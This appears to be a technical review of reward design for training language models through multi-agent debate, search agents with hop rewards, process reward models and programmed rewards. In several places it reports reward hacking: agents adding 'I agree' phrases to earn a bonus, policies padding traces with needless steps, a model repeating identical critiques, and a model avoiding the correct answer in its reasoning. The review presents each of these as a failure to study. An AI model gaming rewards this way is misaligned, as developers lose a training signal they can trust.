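Only debates in which the agents disagree produce DPO pairs. Exactly two of the three agents say "Horsham", the false answer, in 38.4 percent of debates, and exactly two say "London" in 9.6 percent. So four in five pairs favor the false answer, the same rate at which the model gave it before training. Training on these pairs makes the model give the false answer more often.

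After one round of training, all three agents in the car example answered 300. Correct labels on other problems can teach a method of calculation that also fixes this one. Wrong labels are probably more harmful on factual questions, because a model can't learn where Mary Shelley was born from correct labels for other writers' birthplaces. Samanta and colleagues warn that their method needs a reasonably competent model and may amplify the model's biases.

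*Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses consensus in a similar way. Its agents look for errors in their own reasoning, criticize two peers and then revise. An agent that changes its answer must add a new step of reasoning. A single model then trains with GRPO, mostly rewarded for matching the group's consensus answer, with smaller rewards for format and brevity. Computing the reward again requires no answer key.

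Across six models, training on debate raised accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school mathematics problems, by an average of 8.9 points. The trained models, each answering alone, also scored 2.4 points higher than three untrained agents debating. The study compared the trained models only with the original models and untrained debate, so it doesn't show whether training on majority votes would have worked as well. Models under 3 billion parameters lost accuracy after the second round of training, although less random sampling recovered up to 76 percent of the loss.

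### Using correct answers to train a critic

With an answer key, a developer can train models toward the correct answer even when most of them get it wrong. *ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024) trains an actor model to answer questions and a critic model to comment on the answers. At each round, the method generates one ordinary exchange and two guided ones. One guided exchange uses a prompt containing the correct answer to steer the models toward it, and the other uses a prompt containing a wrong answer to steer them away from the correct one.

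The method then estimates how useful each response is by simulating another round several times and recording how often the actor ends up right. For example, if the actor is right in two of five simulations after the ordinary response and in four of five after the response guided toward the truth, the gain is 0.4. If the gain exceeds a preset threshold, the guided response becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair. A misleading response that lowers accuracy enough becomes the rejected one, with the ordinary response preferred. The method trains the critic first, then the actor.

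Estornell and colleagues report that the trained pair outperformed leading multi-agent methods on a wide range of benchmarks. However, they reward a comment for its effect on the final answer, so a false comment can be rewarded if it leads to the correct answer. For example, a critic that said Mary Wollstonecraft wrote *Frankenstein* might well steer the actor to the correct answer, "London".

MADA-RL also separates the two roles. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, trained three generators and three critics from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using mathematics problems with known answers. Each generator trained alone. Each critic saw the generators' answers and then wrote its own, earning 2 points if it was correct, plus an adjustment for length. To encourage critics to improve on the generators, the method subtracts twice the generators' accuracy on that question. Leaving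 length aside, the critic's advantage is:

| Generators correct | Critic correct | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | +2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 of 3 | +1.33 | −0.67 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.00 | −2.00 |

A right critic scores 2 points more than a wrong one in every row, even though the term appears to reward critics most for rescuing a failed group. Subtracting the same number from the reward for every response to a question can change how noisy policy-gradient updates are, but not their average direction, and GRPO approximates this kind of update. So there is little reason to expect the term to teach correction in particular. Consistent with that, replacing it with the usual GRPO advantage lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.095).

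The full system averaged 41.9 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.9 percent for the untrained model in the same debate format. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, using a similarly small set of added weights, scored 41.3 percent in that format. The 0.6-point difference between the two trained systems is well within the noise. Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their system with voting at an equal inference budget. The system generates about 34,000 tokens per question, enough for many independent answers.

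### Self-debate and private critique

Among methods that train on known correct answers, the strongest results come from one that trains a single model. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL). The model first writes eight responses to a mathematics problem, each of which earns +1 if its final answer is correct and −1 if not. SDRL drops problems on which all eight are right or all are wrong. For the remaining problems, it shows the model two of the responses and asks for a new answer, which also earns +1 or −1. SDRL then uses both sets of responses to update the model.

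The two responses can be a random pair, or one can give the most common answer and the other the second most common. Random pairs sometimes agree, which teaches the model to confirm a good answer instead of always revising. Pairs of the second kind always disagree, and the two responses appear in random order so that the model cannot learn to favor whichever comes first.

Suppose five of the eight first responses answer 12, two give the correct answer, 15, and one answers 9. MACA would use 12 as the label. SDRL instead gives the two correct responses an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. It then shows the model one response that answers 12 and one that answers 15. If six of the eight second responses answer 15, those six get +0.58 and the two wrong ones get −1.73. The model is learning both to solve the problem and to choose between conflicting solutions.

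The natural baseline is the same reinforcement learning applied only to first answers. Liu and colleagues tested both versions with five agents on MATH500 and three sets of competition problems. The table gives the average accuracy (%) of a vote over the agents' first answers, followed by that of a vote after one round of debate. The SDRL figures are for frequency-based pairs.

| Model | First answers only: vote → debate | SDRL: vote → debate |
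|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 → 33.6 | 34.1 → 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.8 → 52.9 | 54.2 → 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.2 → 53.6 | 56.7 → 61.6 |

After ordinary training, the largest model did slightly worse with debate than with the vote, but after SDRL it did 4.9 points better. SDRL also raised the accuracy of a single response from 52.7 to 56.3 percent. SDRL generates up to twice as many responses per training problem as the number set for first answers, and this extra practice could account for part of the gain. Voting remains competitive even after SDRL. The largest model scored 65.0 percent with a majority vote over 32 answers (four for MATH500), though that used more responses than the debate did.

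To explain the gain, Liu and colleagues extend the counting model behind the martingale argument. An agent still adds one count for each answer it reads, but now also adds m counts of its own after examining the reasoning. They call this step private critique. As before, S is the agent's total count, p its probability of being right and n the number of answers it reads. Let b be the expected number of critique counts that go to the right answer. The advantage of the critique is δ = b − mp, and if peers are as reliable as the agent, its expected new probability is

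$$E[p'] = p + \frac{\delta}{S + m + n}$$

In the earlier example, an agent with five counts and a p of 0.6 reads five answers. It now also adds five critique counts. If three of those go to the right answer, the critique repeats the agent's existing belief, so δ is zero and p stays at 0.6. If four do, δ is 1 and p rises to about 0.67. If only two do, p falls to about 0.53. Reading other answers does not change p on average here unless the agent can tell which are better.

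The same model predicts that the benefit soon fades. The denominator grows with each round, so an equally good critique moves the agent less. Voting also helps less as the agents' answers become more correlated. With a correlation of ρ, N agents count as about N/(1 + (N−1)ρ) independent voters, so five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than two. In the experiments, accuracy on the three competition sets did rise in early rounds and then decline.

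The theorem is nearly true by definition, since δ stands for whatever pushes an agent toward the truth beyond counting its peers' answers. The training method is better evidence for the claim. During training, SDRL only has one model compare two of its own solutions, without any discussion between separate agents, and that was enough to make later debates more useful. It is less clear whether this would work for facts, since a bare claim such as "born in London" includes no reasoning to check.

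### Confidence and debate phrases

Agents can earn rewards for correct revisions without discussing anything. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained agents to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to consider their peers' confidence. The reward combined correctness with a score that is highest on average when stated confidence matches the chance of being right. Reportedly, the agents stopped engaging with one another during training and wrote only a final answer, so the researchers also rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think".

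A reward for such phrases is heuristic, and an agent can earn it by writing "I agree" before the answer it would have given anyway. None of the paper's main comparisons isolates the phrases' effect on accuracy. The training ablation removes the confidence reward and leaves a model trained only to choose the best answer, so it can't show whether agents that sound more engaged are more often right.

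### Gains over a fair baseline

The next table sets each method against the most demanding baseline available. Gains are in percentage points.

| Method | Source of reward | Benchmark | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACA with DPO | Majority answer after debate | GSM8K and MATH | DPO on first-round votes | +7.6 |
| Debate, Train, Evolve | Consensus answer, format, brevity | GSM-Plus | Untrained debate | +2.4 |
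| Debate, Train, Evolve | As above | GPQA / ARC-Challenge (science) | Untrained debate | +1.5 / 0.0 |
| ACC-Collab | Simulated effect on reaching the correct answer | Wide range | Other multi-agent methods | Reported as higher |
| SDRL, one model alone | Correct first and second answers | Four mathematics sets | Same training, first answers only | +1.3 to +3.6 |
| SDRL, in debate | As above | As above | As above | +2.2 to +8.0 |
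| MADA-RL | Correct answer, brevity | Five mathematics sets | Ordinary reinforcement learning, same debate format | +0.6, not significant |
| Confidence training | Correct answer, accurate confidence | MMLU | Majority vote, untrained model | +0.5 and +0.9 |

Few of these results concern factual questions. The SDRL and MADA-RL evaluations used only math problems. The benchmarks in Debate, Train, Evolve included three sets of science questions, which test both recall and reasoning. On one of them, ARC-Challenge, the trained models only matched debate between untrained models on average.

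One of MACA's headline results is a 16.3-point gain on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, after training only on mathematics. The Qwen model's score rose from 0.5 to 16.8 percent, which is still below the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing at random among GPQA's four options. Before training, the model must usually have failed to give a usable answer, and most of its gain could come from giving one more often. Llama's rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.0 to as much as 64.6 percent, is more credible evidence of better answers, but those questions test everyday associations more than specific facts.

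The confidence training on MMLU is the closest to a factual comparison with voting. Qwen's accuracy was 76.4 percent with voting and 76.9 percent with the training, while Llama's was 71.1 and 72.0 percent. The vote needed five responses per question, while the debates ran for five rounds among five agents. Because MMLU is multiple choice, these scores can't show whether a model trained this way would state fewer falsehoods when writing freely, or decline a question it couldn't answer.

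## Do rewards for intermediate hops make multi-hop answers more accurate?

Answering a multi-hop question takes intermediate steps, which developers can often check. If an answer depends on two facts, they can reward the model for finding each one, not only for the final answer. Most tests of this idea use search agents, which are language models that query a search engine as they reason. The results below are therefore about answers a model looked up, and are weaker evidence about facts it recalls from memory.

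### Right answers without the hops

A model can answer a multi-hop question correctly without making the hops. Soon after HotpotQA appeared in 2018, researchers found that models reading one passage at a time could answer many of its questions. One question in *SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) asks which American actor born on February 15, 1914 stars in *An Annapolis Story*. A single passage giving Kevin McCarthy's profession and date of birth is enough to pick him, although the question seems to require finding the film's cast and then a birth date.

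Researchers tried to prevent such shortcuts in later datasets. MuSiQue used linked questions, and *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two other attempts. 2WikiMultihopQA supplies the evidence and reasoning path for each question, and Bamboogle consists of 125 handwritten two-hop questions that search engines struggle to answer directly.

### The search loop and its outcome reward

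Standard retrieval-augmented generation retrieves documents once and then writes an answer (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*). A search agent instead works in a loop. It writes its reasoning and a query, and a program runs the query and adds the results to the agent's context. The agent then reasons again and either searches further or answers.

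Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, use a typical reward for this loop:

$$r = \mathrm{F1}(\text{answer}, \text{reference}) \times r_{\text{format}}$$

The format term is 1 if the agent used the required tags and 0 otherwise. Other systems use exact match, or subtract a penalty for bad formatting.

Search-R1 (2025) is the standard example of training on outcomes alone. Its training updates exclude the retrieved documents because the model didn't write them. *OASES* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared systems built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model across five question sets, four of them multi-hop. Outcome rewards proved a strong baseline, with Search-R1 averaging an F1 of 42 out of 100, compared with 35 for an agent that relied on prompting and 27 for a single round of retrieval.

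Outcome rewards treat every step alike. With GRPO, a wrong final answer lowers the probability of everything the agent wrote, including a good first query. To estimate how often this happens, Wu and colleagues counted a penalized step as likely correct if successful attempts at the same question had also retrieved all the documents that step retrieved. With Qwen2.5-7B, 44 percent of penalized steps met this criterion. It can count bad steps as correct, because successful attempts also retrieve useless documents, but the result suggests that outcome rewards often discourage good searches.

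### Rewards for finding known pages or entities

When developers know which pages an answer requires, they can reward an agent for finding them. StepSearch (2025) does this with text similarity. If C is the similarity between the known pages and what the agent has retrieved after t searches, and P is a penalty for retrieving the same documents again, the reward for a search is:

$$r_t = (C_t - C_{t-1}) - P_t$$

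Comparisons of StepSearch with Search-R1 give mixed results on whether rewarding intermediate hops helps. StepSearch scored 6.5 F1 points higher in the tests by Wen and colleagues, but only 0.4 points higher in the *OASES* comparison. When Wu and colleagues trained both systems on the same data, StepSearch scored 0.8 points lower across seven question sets. It was 0.8 points ahead on the four multi-hop sets, so its losses came from single-hop questions. Even in this comparison, the systems used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the effect of the rewards can't be isolated.

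Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *InfoAgent*. They generated questions from linked Wikipedia entities, so they knew which entities an agent had to find. In one question, the agent must name a baseball pitcher's first major-league team, and the pitcher is identified only by clues such as the history of the Virginia county where he was born. The agent must work out that the county is Arlington and the pitcher is Bill Dailey, then find his first team, the Cleveland Indians.

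To the usual outcome reward, the experiment added partial credit for failed searches:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \lambda \times \dfrac{\text{entities found}}{\text{entities needed}} & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

(The equation in the paper takes a maximum with 1, but the accompanying description requires a minimum.) A small model judged whether the retrieved text covered each entity. With Qwen3-14B, the accuracy in percent on three sets of difficult search questions was:

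| Question set | Outcome only (λ = 0) | Bonus, λ = 0.5 | Bonus, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Xbench-DS | 40.9 | 39.6 | 37.5 |

At the highest bonus weight, the reward during training stayed about 0.2 above that of the outcome-only run, but accuracy during training did not differ significantly, and all three benchmark scores were lower. Some of these drops are small enough to be noise, but there is no sign of an improvement. Part of the extra reward required no learning, because the bonus rewarded entities that failing agents would have found anyway.

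### How partial credit can favor collecting evidence

In the baseball question, an agent could find Bill Dailey's page and still name the wrong team, because he also played for the Minnesota Twins. Suppose that Arlington County and Bill Dailey are the two required entities, and that an agent makes four attempts. Each cell shows the reward followed by the GRPO advantage.

| Attempt | Outcome only | With the bonus, λ = 0.9 |
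|---|---|---|
| Finds both, answers "Cleveland Indians" | 1 → +1.73 | 1 → +1.04 |
| Finds both, answers "Minnesota Twins" | 0 → −0.58 | 0.9 → +0.79 |
| Finds only the county, answers wrongly | 0 → −0.58 | 0.45 → −0.35 |
| Finds neither, answers wrongly | 0 → −0.58 | 0 → −1.48 |

With the bonus, training reinforces the whole attempt that ends in "Minnesota Twins", including the false answer. Finding the evidence earns 90 percent of the full reward, so only 10 percent depends on reading it correctly.

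The cap ensures that a wrong answer never earns as much as a right one, but a less accurate strategy can still earn more on average. An agent that is right with probability p, and finds a share R of the entities when it is wrong, has an expected reward of p + (1 − p)λR. At λ = 0.9, an agent that is right 40 percent of the time and finds half the entities when it is wrong earns 0.67 on average, while one that is right only 30 percent of the time but always finds every entity earns 0.93.

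Zhang and colleagues suggest two other reasons why the bonus failed. It applied to the whole attempt, so the search that found an entity received no specific credit. The questions may also have been easy enough for the outcome reward to teach most of what the agent needed. This second reason is plausible because the researchers kept only questions that the agent had solved in between a quarter and three quarters of its attempts. Even with a 25 percent chance of success, an agent fails all eight attempts in a group only about 10 percent of the time, so partial credit was rarely the only signal.

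### Rewards for gains in answerability

OASES rewards evidence according to how much it improves the answer. After each search, the model answers the original question using what it has gathered so far, and a program scores that provisional answer against the reference. With γ for the score and α for the weight of the hop reward, search t earns:

$$r_t = \alpha(\gamma_t - \gamma_{t-1}), \qquad \gamma_t = \mathrm{F1}(\text{provisional answer}_t, \text{reference})$$

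The agent receives each hop reward for the search that produced the gain, and it still receives a separate reward equal to the final answer's F1. Over a whole attempt, the hop rewards add up to α times the last score minus the first. Adding searches that leave the answer unchanged therefore doesn't increase the total, whereas it could if every plausible query earned a fixed bonus.

In one example, the agent needs the birthday of the director of *The Opposite of Sex*. Before searching, it guesses April 20, 1962. The first search identifies the director as Don Roos, and the agent changes its guess to April 14, 1950. The second search finds the correct date, April 14, 1955. The three answers score 0.333, 0.667 and 1, so the reward for each search is about a third of a point before weighting. The first search was rewarded even though it didn't return a birth date, because the new guess happened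 to include "14".

Another example shows how arbitrary partial word matches can be. The question asks where the director of *Legally Blonde* studied, and the reference answer is the California Institute of the Arts. The agent first guesses the University of Southern California (USC), which scores 0.444 because it shares "of" and "California" with the reference. After a search, it guesses the University of Melbourne, which shares only "of" and scores 0.286. The search therefore receives a penalty, though both guesses are wrong. (The reference answer fits the director of the sequel, *Legally Blondes*, which is the title the agent searched for. The search returned the original film, so it may have deserved the penalty anyway.)

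Zhang and colleagues report that OASES beat the strongest competing system by an average of 4.1 F1 points. The fairer comparison is with their own system trained without hop rewards or practice on provisional answers. OASES beat that version by 2.2 points on HotpotQA, 1.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 1.9 on MuSiQue. They ran no significance tests, and their two tables give different 2WikiMultihopQA scores for the full system, 58.1 and 59.7, a difference almost as large as the gain on that set.

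The hop reward worked only when the researchers also trained the model to give good provisional answers. Without that training, all five evaluators they tried, including the agent itself and GPT-4o, led to lower scores than the outcome-only baseline on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. One example suggests why. An agent trained only to search found that the East Sitting Hall in the White House was first used as a reception room, and its final answer was correct. But when asked for a provisional answer from the same evidence, it copied a population figure from an example in its prompt. A reward based on that answer would have scored a successful search as useless.

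### Rewards for the quality of a search

SmartSearch judges the queries themselves. In the Kevin McCarthy example, a search for "birthdate of Kevin McCarthy" returned a politician born in 1965, and the agent failed to answer. Adding the word "actor" brought up the right person. A good query must meet two conditions: most of its results must be new, and a model that sees the reference answer must judge that the query was necessary and returned the expected information. With c as the value of a query, the combined reward for the answer and the queries is:

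$$r = \begin{cases} \max(1 - c\,n_{\text{bad}},\ r_{\min}) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \min(c\,n_{\text{good}},\ r_{\max}) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A failing agent can therefore earn more reward by making more good queries, up to a cap. The check for new results makes it harder to earn this reward by repeating a search. Compared with standard GRPO at the same stage of training, this reward raised average F1 from 44.7 to 45.9 and exact match from 34.8 to 35.8 percent.

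The same query scores helped more when Wen and colleagues used them to select examples for imitation. Training only on correct attempts with no bad queries gave an F1 of 40.9, compared with 38.2 for training on all correct attempts, despite using only 60 percent of the data. Selection avoids the problem of partial credit because it excludes every attempt with a wrong answer.

ARBOR uses written criteria, called rubrics, that change as the agent learns. A language model compares a successful attempt with weaker ones and drafts rubrics describing what the better search did. ARBOR keeps a draft only if its scores vary between attempts and don't correlate negatively with answer F1. The language model then merges similar drafts into general rubrics, and ARBOR discards those that stop distinguishing between attempts or start scoring wrong answers higher. The most used rubric, "Precise Entity-Attribute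 Targeting with Canonical Framing", roughly means that the agent should identify the right person or thing by its standard name before looking up facts about it.

To score a group, a judge model compares pairs of attempts under two rubrics. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. With s for an attempt's average score, the reward is:

$$R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.1\,(s_i - \bar{s})$$

The base reward is the answer's F1 score, or −1 if the format is invalid. ARBOR also divides negative rubric scores by four, so the judge can add at most about 0.1 and subtract much less.

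This small term matters most when all the answers are equally good or bad. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. Suppose four attempts all score zero on F1, and the judge scores two of them higher by the same margin. Those two get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if two had been right and two wrong. Here, the judge's scores for the search are the entire training signal. For Qwen3-8B, the rubrics reduced the share of groups with identical rewards from 40.7 to 23.4 percent. More groups therefore affected training, though not all of them necessarily improved the model.

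ARBOR's largest gain over GRPO in average judged accuracy was 4.2 points, with Qwen3-8B rising from 56.9 to 61.1 percent on four multi-hop sets. Qwen3-Plus graded these answers, but it had also written the rubrics and judged the searches during training. Liu and colleagues therefore had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which played no part in training, grade the answers again. The table shows ARBOR's gains over GRPO in points.

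| Agent | Judged by Qwen3-Plus | Judged by DeepSeek | Exact match | F1 | F1 on MuSiQue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +4.0 | +3.6 | +1.8 | +1.8 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.2 | +4.0 | +2.0 | +2.4 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.0 | +1.9 | +1.5 | +1.0 | −1.2 |

The gain also appears with an independent judge, so it isn't just a result of how Qwen3-Plus grades. Measured by exact match with the reference answer, the gain is about half as large, except with the largest agent, where it is closer to the judges' figure. Judges can accept correct answers that are worded differently, so their larger figure isn't necessarily wrong. Each test set has only 125 to 200 questions, so each average score has a sampling margin of roughly 3 points. Comparing systems on the same questions reduces the uncertainty in the difference, but a gain of 1 or 2 points is still weak evidence of improvement.

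The results are least encouraging on MuSiQue, the dataset built most deliberately to require every hop. F1 scores barely rose for one agent and fell for the other two. Judged accuracy rose by 1.3 and 2.9 points for the two smaller agents but did not rise for the largest.

Rubrics can also make answers worse. In one test, a model wrote a fixed rubric for each question from the reference answer, before seeing any attempts. These rubrics raised judged accuracy by 1.3 points for the smallest agent, made no difference for the middle one and lowered it by 4.1 points for the largest.

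### Evidence and plausible steps

StepSearch's reward and InfoAgent's bonus are tied most directly to evidence, because they compare what the agent retrieved with a known list. Neither checks whether the agent understood what it retrieved. SmartSearch's reward is also tied to evidence, but a model judges whether the results contain the information the agent searched for.

OASES bases its rewards on the reference answer, and only indirectly on evidence. Its prompts let the model use what it already knows, so a lucky guess can earn the same reward as a supported answer. If an agent wrongly concluded from a search that Mary Wollstonecraft wrote *Frankenstein* and changed its answer to "London", it would earn the full gain. If it had already guessed "London" before searching, a search that confirmed the real author would earn no hop reward.

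ARBOR mostly scores steps on whether they are plausible. Its rubrics describe good searching in general, and the instructions for writing them exclude checks of the facts in the answer. The correlation test ties the rubrics only loosely to correct answers, because a rubric passes with any correlation of zero or more.

Bonuses tied more closely to evidence did not produce larger gains in these experiments. InfoAgent's bonus was among the most directly tied and didn't help, while ARBOR's was the least tied and did. InfoAgent doesn't credit specific searches, but that can't fully explain its result, because ARBOR and SmartSearch also apply one reward to a whole attempt. The size of the bonus may matter more. ARBOR worked best at a weight of 0.1 and less well at higher weights, whereas InfoAgent's bonus gave up to 0.5 or 0.9 for a wrong answer. A small hop reward can separate attempts with equal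 answer scores, but a large one weakens the incentive to answer correctly.

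## What do step scorers and text-feature rewards reinforce?

The rewards for search agents mostly relied on known pages, known entities or a reference answer. For an ordinary reasoning trace, nobody has a list of the steps a good solution should contain. A developer can instead train a process reward model to score each step, or write a short program that rewards visible features of the trace, such as its length. The evidence on these two approaches concerns mathematical answers, except for one study of a judge's verdicts.

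### Learning to score a step

Developers often build a process reward model by replacing a language model's word-predicting layer with one that outputs a number. The model reads the problem and the trace so far, and gives the latest step i a score r between 0 and 1. With y as the step's label (1 for good, 0 for bad), training lowers this loss:

$$L = -\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \,\right]$$

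Scoring a good step at 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while scoring it at 0.1 adds 2.3.

People can label each step as correct or incorrect, but this is slow and expensive, so many developers estimate the labels automatically. They have a model continue the solution several times from a given step, much as ACC-Collab did for debate responses. The step's label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer.

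A correct step does not always make the right answer more likely, as Liu and colleagues point out in their survey of reward models. On factual questions, the correctness and success-rate labels can even rank two steps in opposite order. Suppose a policy answering the *Frankenstein* question begins with "Mary Shelley wrote it" but then gives the wrong birthplace in three of eight continuations. That true step gets a success-rate label of 0.63. If the policy instead begins with "Mary Wollstonecraft wrote it" and all eight continuations end in "London", the false step gets 1. A scorer trained on success rates would learn to score the false step higher. Some newer scorers predict correctness and the chance of success separately, which would at least show where the two conflict.

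### Sum, product or minimum

A trace has several steps, so the developer has to combine their scores. Multiplying them treats each score as a probability and estimates the chance that every step is correct. Taking the minimum gives the trace the score of its lowest-scoring step. Reinforcement learning sums the scores by default, because it maximizes total reward when each step is rewarded separately.

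The choice matters when a policy can add steps that are true but useless. Suppose a process reward model scores three solutions to a math problem. The first has three correct steps, each scored 0.9. The second has an error in its last step, so its scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The third has the same error and adds four steps that restate the question, each scored 0.95. Each cell below gives the combined score, followed by the GRPO advantage.

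| Solution | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.7 → −0.52 | 0.73 → +1.41 | 0.9 → +1.41 |
| Wrong | 2.1 → −0.88 | 0.24 → −0.61 | 0.3 → −0.71 |
| Wrong, with padding | 5.9 → +1.40 | 0.20 → −0.80 | 0.3 → −0.71 |

Training on the sum of the step scores reinforces the padded wrong solution and discourages the correct one. The minimum ignores the padding, and the product slightly penalizes it. But the product also penalizes solutions that need to be long. Twenty sound steps scored at 0.95 each have a product of only 0.36. The minimum would give 0.95 to a trace that restates the question and never attempts the hard step, so the developer still needs a check on the final answer.

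### From choosing answers to training a model

Step scorers first proved useful for reranking, where the scorer chooses among finished answers and the policy doesn't change. They have worked less well as a training reward.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) studied both uses on GSM8K in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as feedback on steps, and needed less labeling. Step feedback improved the reasoning. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the best system reduced the share with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0 percent to 3.4 percent. A reward model that imitated step feedback could also improve the reasoning.

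The best-known success came a year later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a process reward model on about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to MATH problems. They then ranked up to 1,860 solutions per problem by the product of each solution's step scores. The top-ranked solution was correct for 78 percent of problems, compared with 72 percent using a scorer trained on final answers and 70 percent using a majority vote. They used the step scores only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

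The report on DeepSeek-R1 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It says they can rerank answers well, but gives three reasons for not using them in large-scale training. General reasoning is hard to divide into clear steps. Automatic labels for those steps may be poor, and human labeling is hard to scale. A policy trained against a process reward model will also learn to exploit it, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model, which takes more resources. Liu and colleagues suggest that having too few step labels may make these reward models noisier and easier to exploit.

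Training is a harder test for a scorer than reranking. Reranking applies the scorer to a limited number of answers from a fixed policy, whereas training changes the policy with every update and moves it toward whatever the scorer overrates.

### Needless steps, long wrong answers and repeated critiques

The padding in the table above has happened in practice. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that scorers that were good at choosing mathematical answers could fail to help training, or could make the trained model worse than one rewarded only for correct answers. Some of these scorers gave high rewards to models that repeated correct but unnecessary steps. The paper proposes two remedies so that extra steps don't keep adding to the total reward. One caps the reward for each step, and the other rewards differences between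 neighboring steps.

Even reranking fails if there are enough candidates. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had Llama-3.2-3B answer each GSM8K question up to 512 times and used a general-purpose reward model to choose one answer. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent with fewer samples and fell to 71.5 percent at 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, their test outside mathematics, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent. Larger samples were more likely to include an answer that the reward model scored too highly.

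One such answer was to a problem in which Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond. The task was to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 200 − 100 = 100 pounds. The response numbered its steps, defined its variables and explained each calculation, but it took Raymond's amount to be half of David's instead of half of Sarah's and answered 50. The reward model scored it in the 99.8th percentile of all responses. The example shows that a learned scorer can rate work very highly when it only looks careful. This reward model scores whole responses, though, so we can't tell how a process reward model would have scored the faulty step. Process reward models have their own length bias, which Liu and colleagues describe as pervasive.

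Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that when training ran for long enough, a process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. They trained models to compare two responses, write a critique and give a verdict on which was better. The outcome reward depended on the verdict, and the process reward on how closely the critique matched the main points of a human critique. Responses became excessively long, and the model repeated identical critiques, presumably because the similarity measure counted each copy as another match. An earlier version of the process reward measured only how many of the human's points the critique covered, which led the model to make far too many criticisms.

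### Paying for steps only when the answer is right

After finding the repeated critiques, Wang and colleagues told the similarity scorer to check for repetition first. Their method also gives 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right verdict, plus a process reward if the critique is good. A model can't make up for a wrong verdict with a plausible critique, whereas InfoAgent gives partial credit for failed searches.

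The measured benefit of this rule is small. The paper reports an average accuracy of 64.8 percent for its 7-billion-parameter model, but its seven benchmark scores average 63.4. By the corrected average, the process reward raised accuracy by 1.9 points over training on verdicts alone. Withholding it from wrong verdicts accounted for 0.6 of those points, and accuracy improved on only five of the seven benchmarks.

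The method also addresses DeepSeek's complaint about retraining. The researchers trained a second model to predict the process reward where no human critique existed, and kept updating it as the policy changed. A version trained only once became steadily less accurate. The whole method made each training step 26 percent slower for the smaller model and 17 percent for a 32-billion-parameter one. That slowdown is manageable, but the updates still depend on a supply of human critiques.

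Step rewards may be more useful for judging which of two responses is better than for mathematics. When Gemini 2.5 Pro made such judgments, 26 percent of its correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. Correct answers to MATH problems rarely came with invalid reasoning, because a faulty solution seldom reaches the right number by chance. Factual questions with only a few possible answers are more like the verdicts, because they are easier to guess. An outcome reward on a true-or-false question will often reinforce a lucky guess, so the case for checking the reasoning is stronger, although these experiments did not test this.

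### Rewards for length, format and step count

In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) searched for programmed rewards that work. They had a language model write 50 short programs over five rounds, showing it the results of earlier rounds. They used each program as a reward in a separate GRPO run to train Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K. Every run also included three fixed rewards, two for using the required tags and one for the correct answer.

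The study ranks these rewards by an F1 score that differs from the word-overlap F1 used for multi-hop answers. Here, a wrong answer lowers precision, and a response with no readable answer lowers recall. Each question counts as exactly one of correct, wrong or unreadable, so the score depends only on accuracy a:

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{1+a}$$

An accuracy of 64.9 percent therefore becomes an F1 of 0.787. The F1 figures are higher than the accuracies but add no information.

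Most programs changed little. The fixed rewards alone gave an F1 of 0.609, while the average for the added programs was 0.596 in the first round and 0.632 in the last. A few had large effects:

| Reward added to the fixed ones | Accuracy (%) | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | Not described |
| Most points for a correct answer after 30 words of reasoning or fewer | 3.0 | Wrote almost no reasoning, then an arbitrary number |
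| −1 if the reasoning contains the correct answer, otherwise +1 | 5.5 | Avoided the correct number, then guessed |
| +3 for 100 to 400 characters of reasoning, otherwise −1 | 9.4 | Cut its working short |
| +3 for at least three lines of reasoning | 64.9 | Wrote six lines on average |

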